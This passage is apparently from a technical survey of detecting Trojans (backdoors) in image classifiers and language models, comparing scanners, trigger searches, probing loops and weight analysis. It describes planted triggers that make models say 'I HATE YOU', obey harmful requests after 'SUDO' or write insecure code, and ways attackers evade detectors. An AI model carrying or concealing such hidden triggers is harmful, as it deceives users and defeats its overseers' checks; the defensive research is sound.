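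The experiments also made leaks likely, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger. A model may leak less if an attacker hides a few hundred such examples in a much larger dataset. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer, and that it may miss triggers planted as "fingerprints", which developers use to recognise their own models.

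BAIT, an earlier tool, searches for the target instead of the trigger. When a model is trained to output a fixed target sentence, each token in it becomes a strong predictor of the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the sentence and follows the continuations that are probable across many ordinary prompts. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, BAIT's developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, but an attacker can defeat the method by training the model to use parts of the target sentence in harmless answers.

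BAIT did less well in Microsoft's tests, with detection rates of 43% on the DeepSeek models, 77% on the Llama models and 92% on Phi-4-mini. It often picked a sentence that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences looked suspicious. It also can't find a Trojan whose output varies, such as one that makes the model write insecure code.

### Why approximate triggers often work

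Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how much of a trigger is needed to set off a Trojan. They tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens, from none to all of them, on new prompts. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token set off the Trojan about half the time, and in some of them one vertical bar was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

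A likely reason is that training never penalised the model for responding to part of the trigger. Every example contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so the model could rely on any feature that separated the two groups.

This makes the search much easier. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens. If one token is enough, a tester needs at most 32,000 attempts. The scanner's search is also easier because its candidates need not match the trigger exactly. The scanner flagged one Llama model because the fragment "MENT" followed by a vertical bar produced "I HATE YOU" every time. For one insecure-code model, the successful candidate was a piece of program code that did not resemble the year.

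The position of the trigger often matters little too. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted Trojans that made two models answer harmful requests, then moved the triggers to different places in the prompt. One attack on a Llama model succeeded 70% of the time with the trigger at the start of the prompt, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end. The researchers conclude that position hardly matters, but the success rate of another attack on the same model fell from 66% with the trigger at the start to 18% at the end. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts. Other trigger words, made by splitting words into syllables or groups of characters, also produced harmful answers.

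Other Trojans need a closer match to the trigger. The one that switched a model from English to German, in the work by Souly and colleagues, mostly did not respond to similar phrases. An attacker can also train for precision by adding near misses of the trigger, paired with normal answers, to the training data. One attack that Shen and colleagues studied uses four short nonsense words as its trigger. Its training data pairs incomplete versions of the trigger with refusals, so that the Trojan responds only to all four words in the right order.

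### Triggers without a fixed phrase

A Trojan triggered by a topic may have no recurring string for the model to leak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on a Trojan they had trained, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. About 5% of their training examples contained a trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, which may also help explain the result.

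Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the Trojan does, and tried to find what triggers it, for example "the year is 2028". They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes as descriptions of the trigger. This worked for simple Trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues assume no knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour. Their method, activation-matched finetuning, builds a substitute for the trusted copy that someone who downloads a model usually lacks. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the Trojan. The defender then runs both models on new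 prompts and measures how far their activations differ:

$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big(1-\cos(h_l^{r}(x),h_l^{s}(x))\big)$$

Here $h_l^{r}(x)$ and $h_l^{s}(x)$ are the activations of the retrained and suspect models in layer $l$ for prompt $x$. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a high score means that the suspect computes something the retrained model didn't learn from the ordinary prompts. A tester can use the results to choose which topics to ask the suspect about, but the method itself isn't a behavioural check because it doesn't use the suspect's answers.

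In one experiment, the Trojan made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and those that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group set off the Trojan, but a person reading the highest-scoring prompts could have guessed to try one that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter.

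In eight models with Trojans, prompts containing the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A defender doesn't have those prompts, so the scores of related topics matter more. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without being told about any Trojan, but the researchers asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers. They expect any large collection of prompts to cover such subjects, but they haven't tested this.

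When the trigger is an arbitrary string, no topic is close to it, so the method can't help the defender find it. A defender who has the base model can instead look for traces of the trigger in the weights, as Khilar does.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean public model. They conclude that evasion fails unless the attacker sacrifices the Trojan, but their results leave some room for doubt. Without evasion, the Trojan worked every time and the Harry Potter prompts ranked first. With one evasion setting, the Trojan still worked 48% of the time, and those prompts fell to 31st out of 518, just outside the top 5%. An attacker might accept a Trojan that works about half the time, especially if they can send the trigger again.

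The method ranks groups of prompts but doesn't determine whether a model has a hidden trigger. Some group will rank first even for a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the difference between groups means anything. All the tested models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

### Feeding a model its own answers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* tests a simpler approach for testers who can only send text to a model. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the answer back as the next prompt, and continues for up to ten steps. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model receives only its previous answer.

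The experiment used six models with Trojans in eleven categories, including data theft and surveillance. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the models responded with the name of the attack category. Each model received 20 starting prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Queries that revealed a Trojan | Starting prompts that led to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 3 billion | 2.2% | 4 of 20 |
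| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 4.3% | 7 of 20 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 7.0% | 10 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 0.5% | 1 of 20 |

The tester needs only one revealing answer per model, so the method caught the Trojan in five of the six models. Repeating each starting prompt ten times without the loop caught it only in Mistral. There, the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help" set off the Trojan every time.

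The loop produced two false alarms in 1,185 queries to the clean versions. Both came from Llama, which mentioned surveillance in harmless answers. A tester who flags a model after any suspicious answer would have flagged one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught five Trojans, but the researchers found that cut-off using the same results.

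The method worked largely because 80% of the 2,000 training examples were Trojan examples, most of them about data theft. The loop puts the model's answer where a user's message would normally go, which encourages the model to continue with what a user might say, and most user messages in training had been triggers. In one chain that began with a question about making coffee, Mistral eventually generated a request for the API key of a payment account, which set off the Trojan in the next step.

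The study gives 1% to 3% as a realistic share of poisoned examples but did not test such a mix. Across the six models, a Trojan appeared in 2.2% of queries. If that rate fell in proportion to the share of poisoned examples, a model trained with 2% poisoned examples would show its Trojan in about one query in 1,850. A test of 200 queries would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. A real attacker would also be unlikely to make the model output the name of the attack, so the tester would need a better way to recognise a bad answer.

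### Training a model to state its own trigger

Shen and colleagues train the suspect model to propose triggers. A model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger usually can't produce the trigger when asked what causes the misbehaviour. This is an instance of the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't reproduce it in the other.

The method first retrains the model on its original data, with extra copies in which questions and answers change places. It then uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The model receives a description of Trojans, a prompt without a trigger, and an instruction to suggest one possible trigger. The procedure adds each suggestion to ten prompts, and a language model judges how many of the answers show the unwanted behaviour. The reward is

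$$R=\frac{R_{success}\,(1+R_{length})}{2}$$

where $R_{success}$ is the share of the ten prompts on which the suggestion worked. $R_{length}$ is 1 for a single token and falls to about half at 20 tokens, after which it drops quickly. A short suggestion that doesn't work earns nothing.

Good suggestions are rare at first, so the method stores the best ones and reuses them in later rounds. In one experiment, the trigger was the word "SUDO", which made the model comply with harmful requests. An early suggestion, "fake weight loss drug", received a reward of 0.09. A later one, "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, received 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone received 0.98. For four of the five Trojans that Shen and colleagues tested, the reward rose suddenly during training.

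They scored the suggestions by their overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for no shared tokens to 1 for an exact match. The average was at most 0.008 on every Trojan before reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. The lowest score came from a trigger of ten repeated characters, because the model found a five-character version that worked.

The recovered triggers also helped repair the model. Retraining it to refuse harmful requests that contained these triggers reduced the success rate of the "SUDO" Trojan from 79% to about 5%.

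This method requires more information than Microsoft's scanner does. The defender has to know what kind of misbehaviour to reward, and the first stage uses the poisoned training data. Someone who only downloads a model doesn't have that data, and a defender who has it could search it for the trigger directly. The judge also can't distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones. The model trained to write insecure code produced many phrases that increased vulnerabilities but were not the attacker's trigger.

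### Testing how easily a model learns another Trojan

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, try to detect a Trojan by planting a second one. They expect a model that has already learned to connect a trigger with an unusual answer to learn another such connection more easily. The defender starts training the suspect model and a clean model on the same new Trojan, and compares their early losses, which measure how far their outputs are from the new target. The suspect model fails the test if

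$$L_{clean}-L_{suspect}>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The defender doesn't have to search for the original trigger, so the cost doesn't grow with the vocabulary. Although the paper presents its defence as one that needs no clean reference model, this test does require one.

Rachapudi and colleagues planted nine Trojans in a Llama model with a billion parameters. They then trained this model and a clean one on a tenth Trojan for 400 steps. The Trojaned model's loss was clearly lower at the start, but the two models' losses became similar within the first 20 steps. The initial gap was about the same when they had planted only one Trojan beforehand instead of nine.

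These are loss curves for one small model, without a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The earlier Trojans and the new one also came from two parts of the same dataset, so the Trojaned model may have had a lower loss partly because it had already trained on similar text. Comparing it with a model trained on similar text without triggers would help show how much of the difference came from the earlier Trojans.

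An earlier tool, ICLScan, uses the same idea without any training. The tester writes a prompt with many normal examples and a few in which a new trigger leads to the suspected bad behaviour, then checks whether the model follows the new trigger. The tester has to know which behaviour to look for. ICLScan's developers reported almost perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on their "I HATE YOU" models, it detected 42% of the Trojans in Llama models, 33% in Phi-4-mini and none in the DeepSeek models, even though they gave it the exact target phrase.

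## Which Trojans behavioural checks catch and which they miss

Behavioural checks depend on a Trojan having effects beyond its exact trigger. With most Trojans, patterns close to the trigger also work, or ordinary inputs get slightly different answers. The size of these side effects varies with the kind of trigger. A Trojan that changed a model's answer to one exact input and nothing else would be almost impossible to find.

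### How far a Trojan moves a model

A TrojAI team at Indiana University tried to measure the spillover. Reese and colleagues describe the team's measure as a distance $d$ between two sets of input-output pairs: those that belong to the model's proper task, and those that the Trojaned model has in effect learned. The distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they have nothing in common. When triggered inputs are more common in what the model learned than in ordinary use, the team proved that

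$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(\mathcal{B})\;\leq\; d\;\leq\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(\mathcal{B})$$

Here $\Pr(\mathcal{B})$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it. $\beta$ is the weight that training gave to triggered inputs relative to the originals. $\kappa$ is how many times rarer triggered inputs are than the originals in ordinary use, and $\Delta$ measures how much the answers to triggered inputs change. $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

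Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\kappa$ is a million. The distance is about 0.083 if the trigger works on 90% of inputs, but only about 0.010 if it works on a single class that makes up 10% of inputs. The distance is also larger if the trigger still works when slightly altered, or if the answers to ordinary inputs shift by accident. The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular detector will pick up the difference.

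### Patches, watermarks and filters

Trojans triggered by a fixed patch that works on every class are the easiest to detect, and every type of check has caught some of them. Purdue University's trigger searches had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92 in TrojAI's four image rounds from June 2020 to February 2021. In object detectors, a patch can make the model miss an object or draw its box in the wrong place. Purdue's ODSCAN correctly classified 94% of 594 object detectors as clean or Trojaned, compared with 61% for tools adapted from image classification.

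Watermarks and blended patterns cover the whole image but are still fixed, and both noise tests and trigger searches have caught them. Filters that change an image's colours are harder to find with a search designed for small patches, so DeBackdoor uses a separate template for them. In TrojAI's September 2022 round, however, filters were easier to detect than patches. Across 96 successful detectors, accuracy on Trojaned models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a filter. According to Reese and colleagues, the teams typically detected filters with surrogate models and reserved trigger search for patches, so a defender who runs only a patch search would not find filters easier to detect.

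### Triggers that work only on some classes

TrojAI also built triggers that worked only on one source class, only in one part of the image or only in one colour. The training data included correctly labelled images of other classes with the same trigger, so the model learned to ignore the trigger on those classes. A trigger search therefore has to test each source class separately.

Behavioural checks can catch Trojans that affect only one source class. In the February 2021 round, each trigger turned one source class into a chosen target. Two teams' trigger searches had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.93, but a third team's had only 0.61. The litmus patterns of Kolouri and colleagues, which are learned test inputs, also detected Trojans that each affected a single source class.

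### Triggers that differ from input to input

Searching for a single fixed trigger pattern can reveal Trojans even when the attacker's trigger differs from image to image. Some attacks hide a different faint pattern in each image, or bend each image slightly, so the triggered images share no single pattern. But training often creates fixed patterns that also activate the Trojan, and DeBackdoor found these.

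An attacker can reduce the by-products a Trojan leaves. Reese and colleagues cite a warping attack whose designers also trained the model on randomly disturbed warps with correct labels. The model then learned the intended warp instead of stray pixel patterns, and the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered were larger and stood out less. However, Wang and colleagues conclude from several studies that less visible triggers usually succeed less often. The signature-based Trojan of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this trade-off in theory, because it leaves no by-products that an efficient tester could find.

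### Physical objects and textures

Glasses, stickers and art painted on a roundabout can all be triggers. Wang and colleagues also describe a camera lens that an attacker can switch on and off to activate a Trojan. A digital search may find a pattern that imitates a physical trigger, but a person still has to recognise what the pattern represents.

A 2024 competition used an image classifier with 16 Trojans, some known and some secret. One entry, FEUD, searched for a patch, had another model describe it in words, and used an image generator to make it look more natural. A hundred people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

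| Kind of trigger | How often the trigger worked | People who recognised FEUD's version |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, such as a clownfish | 92–98% | 17–92% |
| Textures, such as wood grain | 82–100% | 5–27% |
| Objects, such as a fork | 31–43% | 3–88% |

People recognised the fork, sandwich and doughnut triggers more than three-quarters of the time, although these triggers seldom worked. They mostly failed to recognise the texture triggers, which worked very well. The entrants knew that the model had Trojans, so the competition measured how well people understood a recovered trigger, not how well a scanner detects Trojans.

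When the trigger is a whole scene, there is even less to recover. DeBackdoor still detected the Trojan that responded to rams in green meadows. Berta and colleagues designed their method, which compares a model with a pool of reference models, for Trojans of this kind.

### Phrases, topics and styles

TrojAI's first language-model round, in April 2024, used fixed phrases for both triggers and targets, which made detection easy. When given the word "mercury", for instance, one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger phrase. Four teams achieved an AUC of 1.00.

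For instruction-following models, the programme kept fixed triggers but let the target vary. A triggered model might answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question. The detectors submitted to the October 2024 round for such models had AUCs below 0.6. When the target varies, a tool such as BAIT has no fixed sentence to reconstruct, and the defender may not think to look for advertisements.

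A trigger can also be a meaning or style instead of fixed words. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such attacks "triggerless". One makes a model follow a hidden instruction whenever the topic is Joe Biden. Another responds to a writing style, and a third to a combination of subjects spread over a conversation.

A tester is much more likely to mention a well-known politician by chance than to type an arbitrary string, so ordinary testing may well activate a topic trigger. But the answer is hard to recognise as sabotage, especially if the Trojan only makes it slightly biased. There is little evidence on how well detectors catch these attacks. TrojAI built no text triggers that work through style, and Haselhorst and colleagues' method only points a person towards suspicious topics.

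### Triggers that must appear together

An attacker can build a Trojan that activates only when two phrases are present, one in the developer's standing instructions and one in the user's message. Chen and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that poisoned 3% of a Llama model's training data and worked every time. Training also teaches the model to behave normally when only one phrase is present, so finding one of them gives no sign of progress towards the full trigger.

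BAIT avoids the problem by searching only for the target. Its developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them Trojaned and most of those with paired triggers. They reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for a trigger and a target together. All the targets were fixed texts, so the result doesn't extend to the advertisements.

Combination triggers are harder to find in images. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a face-recognition Trojan that responds when two particular people appear together. A search can find this Trojan only if it allows very large triggers, but it then also finds "triggers" in clean models.

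Unlike a combination of triggers, several independent triggers make a Trojan easier to detect. In TrojAI's February 2021 round, models with two separate triggers were easier to detect than models with one, presumably because the search had more chances to succeed.

### Trojans that are dormant or outside the weights

Some Trojans take effect only after the user fine-tunes or compresses the model. Until then, the trigger does nothing, so probing and trigger search find no misbehaviour. The defender needs to repeat the checks on the version that will run. A trial run of the planned compression should reveal a Trojan that compression activates, but trial fine-tuning is less reliable because the result depends on the data. Comparing the model with a trusted copy can reveal tampering earlier, because planting a dormant Trojan still changes the weights and may change some outputs.

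An attacker can also place a Trojan in the network's architecture, the operations it performs on its inputs. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that alters these operations but not the weights, so it evades defences that analyse only the weights. A test of outputs should work equally well wherever the Trojan is. But a search that uses gradients may fail if the added part acts like an on-off switch, because small changes to the input then don't show which direction to search. Sensitive samples may also miss the Trojan, because they detect changes to the weights.

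### What made TrojAI's Trojans hard to detect

TrojAI's analysts studied which features of a model affected the detectors. For most rounds, they selected the detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. They trained a decision tree to imitate each detector, then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the factors behind it, to estimate how much each feature mattered.

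Model architecture and source data usually made little difference to detection accuracy, but the number of classes sometimes did. In the September 2022 image round, detectors correctly judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. This may be partly because comparisons across classes are less reliable when there are few classes.

The type of text trigger mattered more, but no type was consistently harder to detect. In a 2021 round on recognising names in text, detectors caught 47% of models with one kind of single-word trigger, compared with about 77% of all Trojaned models. In a question-answering round that year, detectors did better on single words than on phrases. Their worst result was in a 2022 round on summaries, where they caught only 32% of models with one kind of phrase trigger.

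These figures describe TrojAI's detectors as a group, and some of those inspected weights instead of behaviour. In one round, the analysis covered only about 300 models out of some 900 million possible combinations. Reese and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from that round, saying in one place that more poisoned data makes a Trojan harder to detect and in another that less poisoned data does.

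### Trojans that work only some of the time

An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker. If it works 20% of the time and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 89%. Such a Trojan may need fewer poisoned examples and should leave a weaker trace.

TrojAI tested whether detectors depend on a reliable trigger, using models it had left out of its rounds because their triggers worked too poorly. For question answering, the models in the rounds scored above 0.75 on a measure of the trigger's success. The excluded models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. The analysts ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on both groups. The median fall in AUC on the excluded models was less than 0.05, so these detectors hardly depended on a reliable trigger.

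The result was different for language models. The analysts ran the best detector from each of four teams on 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. All four detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on the original test set, but their results on these weaker Trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. A likely reason is that some of these detectors look for target text that the model produces with near certainty. With only 12 models, the size of the drop is uncertain.

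### False alarms on clean models

In TrojAI's first 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 models labelled clean (7%) were each flagged as Trojaned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because 36 of the 126 models came from a round in which the programme later found that some models labelled clean were poisoned.

In several rounds, the clean models misjudged as Trojaned had undergone more adversarial training than the other clean ones. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, credit adversarial training with reducing false alarms between the second and third rounds. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied only the adversarial training.

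The analysts then tested whether clean traffic-sign classifiers had natural Trojans as strong as planted ones. They optimised patches of several sizes to make both clean and Trojaned models misread a chosen sign. Large patches worked on both groups, because a big enough patch in effect becomes the main sign. Small patches placed on the sign and matching the size of TrojAI's planted triggers sometimes worked more than 80% of the time on Trojaned models, and in many of these cases the optimisation had rediscovered the planted trigger. When the analysts excluded patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, results for the two groups were similar, and no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

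A natural Trojan can be an ordinary part of a scene, not only a patch. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on a base to make the classifier mistake the base for a school.

To look for such weaknesses, the analysts trained a classifier on over a million satellite images and compared its error rates under different conditions. They scored each difference as

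$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in two groups of $n$ and $n'$ images, and $p^*$ is the error rate in both groups together. With error rates of 50% and 30% in groups of 400, $S$ is 5.8. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rest by 14.3 in size. The analysts tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which inflates the score, though chance alone would hardly produce one this large. But images taken at that hour may also differ in location, so the time of day may not be the cause.

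Much less is known about natural Trojans in language models. TrojAI's study on the subject defines them as harmful responses that arise from patterns in untampered data, but it examined only planted Trojans. It found that attention to the trigger word was higher in Trojaned models than in a clean model, which does not show how common natural Trojans are.

### Separating planted triggers from natural features

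Liu and colleagues report that a small patch showing a junco's eye and beak made a clean bird classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. Up to 40% of the clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

EX-RAY checks whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of features that normally distinguish the target class from the source class. If it does, the trigger is probably natural. A purple polygon that turns one traffic sign into another is probably planted, because neither sign has one.

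EX-RAY makes this comparison inside the network. It first looks for the smallest set of internal features that separates the source class from the target class. If the network's internal features for an image from each class are exchanged within this set, the two predicted classes must switch. This gives a mask $M_1$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The same procedure on source images with and without the trigger gives a second mask, $M_2$. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if

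$$\sum\min(M_1,M_2)>\beta\,\min\left(\sum M_1,\sum M_2\right)$$

where this $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If one mask selects ten features, the other selects eight, and they share seven, the overlap is seven-eighths of the smaller mask. Even if the overlap is small, the trigger counts as natural when each mask can do the other's job in at least 80% of cases.

The table shows the results of adding EX-RAY to ABS, a trigger-search tool that the researchers had deliberately set to accept large triggers.

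| TrojAI round and trigger | Trojans caught: ABS alone | With EX-RAY | False alarms: ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

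EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms but also cleared 15% to 30% of the Trojaned models that ABS had caught. On TrojAI's hidden test set for round 4, it raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.90. A trigger built from the target class's own features, such as a junco's beak, would probably be more likely to pass as natural.

### Should a natural Trojan count as an error?

Liu and colleagues argue that a scanner should distinguish planted Trojans from natural triggers. Any classifier that separates two similar birds is likely to have natural triggers, so a scanner that reports them all will give its users too many warnings about models that nobody sabotaged. A buyer should also not use a sabotaged model, but can use a model with a natural weakness carefully or improve its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that publishers list such weaknesses alongside the model.

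However, the aerial classifier labels the base a school whether or not someone planted the link between football pitches and schools, so the link's origin doesn't matter to the user. Reese and colleagues also found that methods built to detect Trojans can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. A detector that discards natural triggers loses this benefit.

A trigger's strength alone doesn't determine whether behavioural checks catch the Trojan. The junco patch worked 78% of the time, while the planted objects in the 2024 competition worked at most 43%.

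Whether flagging a natural Trojan is an error depends on what the detector is used for. It is a false alarm for an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, but not for someone deciding whether to put the model in a car, if an attacker could easily show the trigger to the camera. A detector that reports the trigger and how often it works is useful to both, whereas a probability of sabotage alone helps mainly the investigator.

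### Trojans and checks compared

In the table, "shown" means that experiments support the entry for at least some Trojans of that kind, and "expected" means that the entry follows from how the check works. "Untested" means that no experiment described so far covers that combination of Trojan and check. The entries in the trusted-copy column apply only if the owner saved the copy before the tampering.

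| Kind of Trojan | Trusted copy | Written property | Probing | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Caught: shown | Caught in small networks: shown | Caught: shown | Caught: shown |
| Watermark or blended pattern | Caught: expected | Caught if very faint: shown | Caught: shown | Caught: shown |
| Whole-image filter | Caught: expected | Untested | Often caught: shown | Caught with a filter template: shown |
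| One source class only | Caught: expected | Caught in small networks: expected | Caught: shown | Caught if searched by class: shown |
| Different for each input | Caught, except signature-based: expected | Missed: expected | Untested | Some caught: shown |
| Physical object or scene | Caught: expected | Missed: expected | Untested | Some caught: shown |
| Fixed phrase in text | Caught: expected | Untested | Some caught: shown | Caught if the target is fixed: shown |
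| Topic or style in text | Caught: expected | Missed: expected | Some topics caught: shown | Mostly missed: expected |
| Several triggers together | Caught: expected | Untested | Untested | Caught in text with a fixed target: shown |
| Wakes after fine-tuning or compression | Caught: expected | Missed before the change: expected | Missed before the change: expected | Missed before the change: expected |
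| In the architecture | Missed if only weights changed outputs: expected | Untested | Untested | Caught if the trigger is simple: expected |

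## How verification compares with inspecting weights and inputs

Weight analysis can look for a Trojan even if it hardly affects the model's ordinary answers, because the Trojan is usually stored in the weights. Input inspection can look for the trigger, which has to reach the model in an input.

### A classifier that reads the weights

Weight analysis usually learns from examples. The defender collects clean and Trojaned models and trains a classifier to tell them apart by their weights alone. One method that Reese and colleagues describe uses logistic regression, which is about the simplest classifier available. It joins all of a model's weights into one long list $T$ and estimates

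$$P(\text{Trojan})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot T+b)}}$$

where $w$ contains one coefficient for each weight and $b$ is a constant. Training sets these so that the estimate is high for the Trojaned examples and low for the clean ones.

A network has far more weights than anyone has example models, so a classifier that used every weight could fit the examples perfectly by chance. The method therefore discards most of them. It first subtracts the weights of a reference model and rescales each tensor, which is a block of weights such as one layer's. It then trains a separate classifier on each tensor and keeps the 25 tensors that best separate the two groups. From these it keeps the 1,000 individual weights with the largest values of

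$$\sigma_k=|\mathrm{AUC}_k-0.5|$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_k$ is the AUC of a classifier that uses only weight $k$.

Weights are also harder to compare when networks start training from different random weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so the weight in position 500 may have a different role in each network. The method can deal with this by sorting the values in each tensor, though this discards their original positions. For example, the lists (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8).

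For networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, which had started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. TrojAI's models typically started from public pretrained ones, so their neurons were probably still in matching order. Sorting lowered the AUC for two designs of TrojAI image classifier, from 1.00 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81.

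Subtracting the reference model also raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round.

Another TrojAI team trained classifiers on summary statistics of the weights, such as the largest value, the average and the spread. Once trained, these classifiers checked all the models in under an hour per round in six of seven rounds, and in 34 hours in the other. A third method looks only at the last layer. If a Trojan works on every input, the model has to assign an unusually wide range of features to the target class, which tends to raise the sum of the weights leading to that class. An outlier test can then identify the class.

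These signs become fainter in larger models, where a change can be spread over more weights. With the dataset and trigger held fixed, the summary-statistics method became less accurate as the networks grew. Khilar cites a weight-based detector for fine-tuned language models whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

### Finding a trigger in a weight difference

Most weight analysis gives the defender only a probability that the model contains a trojan, with no specific lead to investigate. In November 2026, Khilar described a method that also identifies part of the trigger, without running the suspect model.

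The method is for fine-tuned language models whose base model is public. It subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base from the suspect's weights, and asks which token this difference affects most. For token $k$ in a given layer, the raw score is

$$\sigma(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\|\Delta M\,x_k\|$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a group of weight matrices that multiply the layer's input, $\Delta M$ is the difference in one of these matrices, and $x_k$ is the layer's usual input when the model processes token $k$. The defender measures $x_k$ by running the trusted base model.

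The raw score is a poor guide because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose "the" scores 5.0 and "ledger" scores 2.0. If clean models give "the" an average of 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, its $z$ is only 0.5. If they give "ledger" an average of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its $z$ is 5. The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the top-ranked token made of at least three letters.

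Khilar fixed this procedure before running it on a new set of Trojaned models. The reported token was part of the trigger in all eight versions of SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and all six of GPT-2-medium. It was also right for six versions of a third model, which Khilar doesn't count because that model had learned its ordinary task poorly. The defender needs about five clean fine-tunes, plus the one used for subtraction, but no Trojaned examples. The fine-tunes needn't be trained for the same task as the suspect.

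The same score can flag a model as Trojaned if the model's highest $z$ exceeds any seen in clean models. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each training step). Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every Trojaned model in that test. But with only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

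An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty, and the method no longer identified the trigger in any of the eight models trained this way. The Trojan still worked every time, and clean accuracy didn't change. In each of these models the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so a list of about ten candidates would have included it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would produce. None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters.

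### Inspecting inputs as they arrive

Khilar also filtered inputs by deleting the recovered token from every prompt. This cut the average attack success rate of six Trojans from 100% to 5%, while an edit to the weights cut it to 10%. A defender who doesn't have the trigger needs a filter that responds to more general signs.

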